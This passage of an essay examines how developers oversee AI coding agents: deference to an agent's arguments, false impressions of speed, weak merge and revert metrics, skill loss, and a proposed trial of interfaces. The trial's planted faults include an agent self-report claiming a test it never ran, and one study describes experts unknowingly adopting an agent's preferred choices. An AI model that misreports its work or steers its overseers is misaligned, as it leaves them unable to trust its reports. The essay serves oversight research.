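The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation, and the evidence for any influence is uncertain. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the p-value of 0.069 comes from a one-sided test, and that a simpler analysis gave 0.037. But the agent's preferences on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. If this exploratory result holds up, an expert can reject the agent's advice on the conclusion and still reach the conclusion that the agent's earlier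 choices favoured. A developer who examines only the finished feature is in a similar position.

The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and slightly more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who followed the agent closely were about as confident as those who didn't.

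Both options were reasonable and nobody accepted a wrong answer, so this wasn't overreliance in the usual sense. Changing your mind after hearing a good argument is often sensible. The 86% isn't an estimate of how often experts defer in ordinary work, because the researchers used one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure the effect. The result does show that an expert's sincere account of a decision can be poor evidence that she made it independently. If a colleague asks the developer why clients can filter by only one priority, she may give the agent's reasons and believe that they were always hers.

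When an AI is wrong, its users can become more confident while their accuracy falls. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered hard questions, with the option to say "I don't know". People who saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions chose that option far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. Real agents are right much more often, so these results are a worst case.

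These experiments varied whether people had access to AI, or what it recommended. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the display instead, and a tidier trace made people more confident in wrong answers, so an interface can also make this problem worse.

### Speed, and the feeling of speed

People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an early 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

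That result is out of date because the tools have changed a great deal. The developers also knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. METR started a larger trial later in 2025, and its early-2026 estimates suggested a speedup instead. Developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

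METR considers even these figures unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers no longer wanted to join because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't speed up the rest. It saves 90 minutes out of 600, or 15%. If she withholds those three, the trial measures only the other seven and finds no saving. The true speedup is therefore probably larger than METR's estimates, but how much larger is unknown.

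Running several agents also makes it unclear how long any one task took. Chen and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem, in which people moved from GitHub Copilot to an agent, OpenHands. The 20 participants were students, though three-quarters had at least three years' professional programming experience. All used Copilot every week, and none had used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands on the same type of problem, either a bug fix, a new feature, or research that involved collecting data from the web. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

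| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Participant's own time per correct solution | 25.1 min | 12.5 min |
| Total time per correct solution, including the agent's work | 25.1 min | 27.9 min |

The agent helped people solve more problems and took up less of their time, but they didn't get a correct solution any sooner. They had about 15 minutes free while it worked, and one participant, with nothing else to do, was "just kind of sitting there". The free time is useful only if developers can do something else with it.

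The halving of participants' own time with OpenHands is less certain than it looks. It covers only correct solutions, and the percentages imply there were about five of these with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. The study also counted every minute with Copilot, but with OpenHands it counted only the time from the agent's last action until it started on the next request, which left out any time a student spent reading the code while the agent was still working. Some of the time saved also had little to do with writing code. Copilot users had to install the right version of Python and each project's packages, which took one of them about eight minutes, while OpenHands did this for its users.

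Despite the agent's convenience, 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better. The overall preference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the study did not test their actual understanding. Participants' comments suggest a reason. One student said of Copilot that "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand the changes". After OpenHands produced ten files of more than 1,000 lines each, another asked it whether it could have simplified its code. Participants rated the agent as more competent than a human programmer, yet tended to prefer Copilot for future work.

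These were novices using an early-2025 agent. At Anthropic, where employees use agents heavily, people now seem to slow the work more than agents do. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company says its employees' agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Making agents faster won't help much if they already spend most of their time waiting, though the waiting isn't a loss in itself because an idle agent costs little.

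### What merge and revert rates miss

In July 2026, He and colleagues (not the *Plan-Then-Execute* group) reported on 802 developers whose number of pull requests rose with AI to 2.09 times the comparison level. The share merged (accepted into the project) and the share later reverted (undone) both stayed flat. This offers some reassurance about quality, since reviewers would presumably have rejected a larger share if the extra pull requests had been mostly poor.

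However, a merge rate measures the reviewers as well as the code. If the code gets worse and tired reviewers also get less strict, the rate can stay exactly where it was. The revert rate has a similar weakness, because it is the product of three things:

revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × chance that someone notices × chance that they respond by reverting

Suppose that 4% of changes have a serious fault, people notice half of these, and they revert half of what they notice. The revert rate is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1%. If faults double to 8%, but people have more code to look after and notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1%.

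The last factor matters too, because developers can fix a fault without reverting the pull request that caused it. When the developer of the task service finds out that her nightly export has been empty for a week, she will probably correct the call to `list_tasks` in the export script, which is a one-line change in a different repository. The pull request that caused the problem was merged and never reverted, so it counts as a success by both measures. Code that works but is needlessly complicated also counts as a success, and the problem appears months later, when somebody has to change it.

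Even if the true fault rate hasn't changed, merging twice as many changes means twice as many faults. A team that merged 100 changes a month and reverted two would now merge 209 and revert about four, with the same number of people to notice the faults. Pull requests also vary in size, so if agents encourage developers to submit smaller ones, the count rises without any more software being finished.

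According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If activity rose by the full 180%, each release now involves more than twice as much activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Counting releases can't show why. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build may not have become any faster, or developers may be producing code that users don't need. The extra activity may also be improving quality, though the download figures are no evidence of that.

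Small studies that check the work itself have mixed results. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted leaving the test unfinished so they could break the problem down and examine what the agent did.

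The judgment-calls study seems to show the reverse. Mediafax reports that three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious methodological errors, as did six of another 11 who worked without one. The agent's users also finished in a median of 65 minutes, versus 90 for the others. But the comparison is weak because those 11 had chosen to work without AI and were less experienced on average. The two results are also compatible, because an agent can prevent mistakes that people make unaided while its heaviest users miss more of the agent's own mistakes.

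### What people learn from the work

To judge an agent's code, people need to be able to read it and find faults in it, and they learn both skills largely by writing code. Shen and Tamkin tested whether AI interferes with that learning in a randomised experiment that Anthropic published in 2026. They recruited 52 mostly junior developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had to complete two tasks with Trio as quickly as possible. One group had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, and the other had only documentation and web search. All the developers then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used.

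Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the non-AI group's score, though reports often call it "17 percent". The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and some of its members spent up to 11 minutes composing requests. ITPro's *‘Not a shortcut to competence’* reports that people without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience.

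The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which was presumably how they learned. This is a particular problem for oversight, because reviewers need to be able to debug when an agent's code goes wrong.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. From screen recordings, the researchers identified six patterns, whose average results appear in The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*:

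| How people used the AI | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegated everything | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started alone and relied on it more and more | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it fix error after error | 24% | 31 min |

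The people in the top row let the AI write the code, but they scored more than twice as high as those who delegated everything and took under five minutes longer. Those in the bottom row, who pasted in one error message after another, were the slowest and learned the least.

But nobody assigned people to these patterns, and a curious or able developer may both ask better questions and do better on a quiz. The AI group also had only about 26 members, so each pattern describes around four people on average. The table is a source of ideas to test, but it doesn't show that asking follow-up questions would raise anyone's score to 86%.

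The study tested a chat assistant over about an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards. An agent leaves its user even less to do, so the loss could be larger. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and an immediate quiz can't show whether the effect grows over months of such use or fades once the library is familiar. A developer who will never use Trio again loses little by not learning it, as long as someone can still maintain the code.

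### Which effects could an interface change?

Some of these effects probably have little to do with the interface. A model that writes fewer faulty lines improves code quality whatever the screen looks like, and a better trace won't help a company that has trouble deciding what to release.

Remedies for deference on judgment calls look more promising. Those Mediafax lists from the study include showing the arguments for both options and asking for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its own. There is reason to doubt the second, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued against them. Writing down a reason might make people hold a view more firmly than mentioning it in a chat, but no one has shown that here. An early answer would at least leave a record, so the developer could later see that she had wanted several priorities and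 the agent had talked her out of it.

An interface can also cut the time agents spend waiting by showing clearly which one needs an answer, as ParallelPilot's dashboard does. Correcting people's false sense of speed would be simpler. A tool could record how long each task took from the first request to the merged change, including rework, and show the developer the total. She would still have to guess how long the work would have taken by hand, which is the estimate METR's participants got wrong.

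To help a developer understand a change, a coding agent could imitate the most successful pattern by asking her a question or two before she merges it. Answering "What happens to existing calls to `list_tasks` that pass two arguments?" takes a minute and might keep the nightly export from breaking. Developers in a hurry would find this irritating, and some would get a second AI to answer. Chou and colleagues' graph of the project is also meant to improve understanding, with less nagging, but its users still scored poorly.

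### A trial that would show it

To find out which of these ideas work, researchers need to give two groups of developers the same agent and different interfaces, plant errors in its work, and come back later to see how the code has held up. The planned experiment on annotated diffs would cover part of this. A fuller trial could run as follows:

1. The researchers record the agent's runs in advance, so that both groups see the same code and the same mistakes. If a developer sends work back, the live agent continues from that point.
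2. Chance assigns each developer to one interface for the whole trial. Switching halfway would make the study cheaper, but what people learned with the first display would carry over to the second.
3. Most runs are sound. The faulty ones need different kinds of fault, such as a changed function that breaks another program, a package install that the diff doesn't reveal, a missing feature, and a self-report that claims a test the agent never ran.
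4. In some runs, the agent also argues for one of two reasonable designs, which a coin flip selects, as in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study. This would show whether either interface makes people less likely to adopt the agent's preference.
5. Developers give their confidence in each run before and after they look at the evidence. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after measure to compare displays of one or several possible analyses by a data agent.
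6. The researchers record the faults caught, the good work rejected, and all the developer's time, including time spent reading while the agent works.
7. About two months later, the developers return to fix a fault in the code they approved and add a feature to it, with no agent to help. A few newcomers who have never seen the code do the same.

The newcomers in the last step would take little effort to include and would be very informative, because merge and revert rates can't show how much the supervising developers learned about the work. If those developers are no faster than the newcomers at maintaining it, they approved it without learning much about it.

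The trial would have to be larger than most of the interface studies so far. Suppose developers catch 30% of the planted faults with the ordinary interface, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of judgments each group needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 91

That assumes every judgment is independent. If each developer judges six faults, her judgments will resemble each other, because some people are more careful than others. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgments, the required number doubles (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2) to about 182 judgments per group, or 31 developers per group and 62 in all. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their final interface on 12 people.

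Planting more faults per person would reduce the number of developers the study would need, but it would also lead them to expect faults. Six faulty runs out of 30 is already a high share. Reviewing 30 runs properly would take each developer a week or two, which at professional rates is expensive for a university research group. The companies that make coding agents could afford it more easily, and they already have the agents, interfaces and users.
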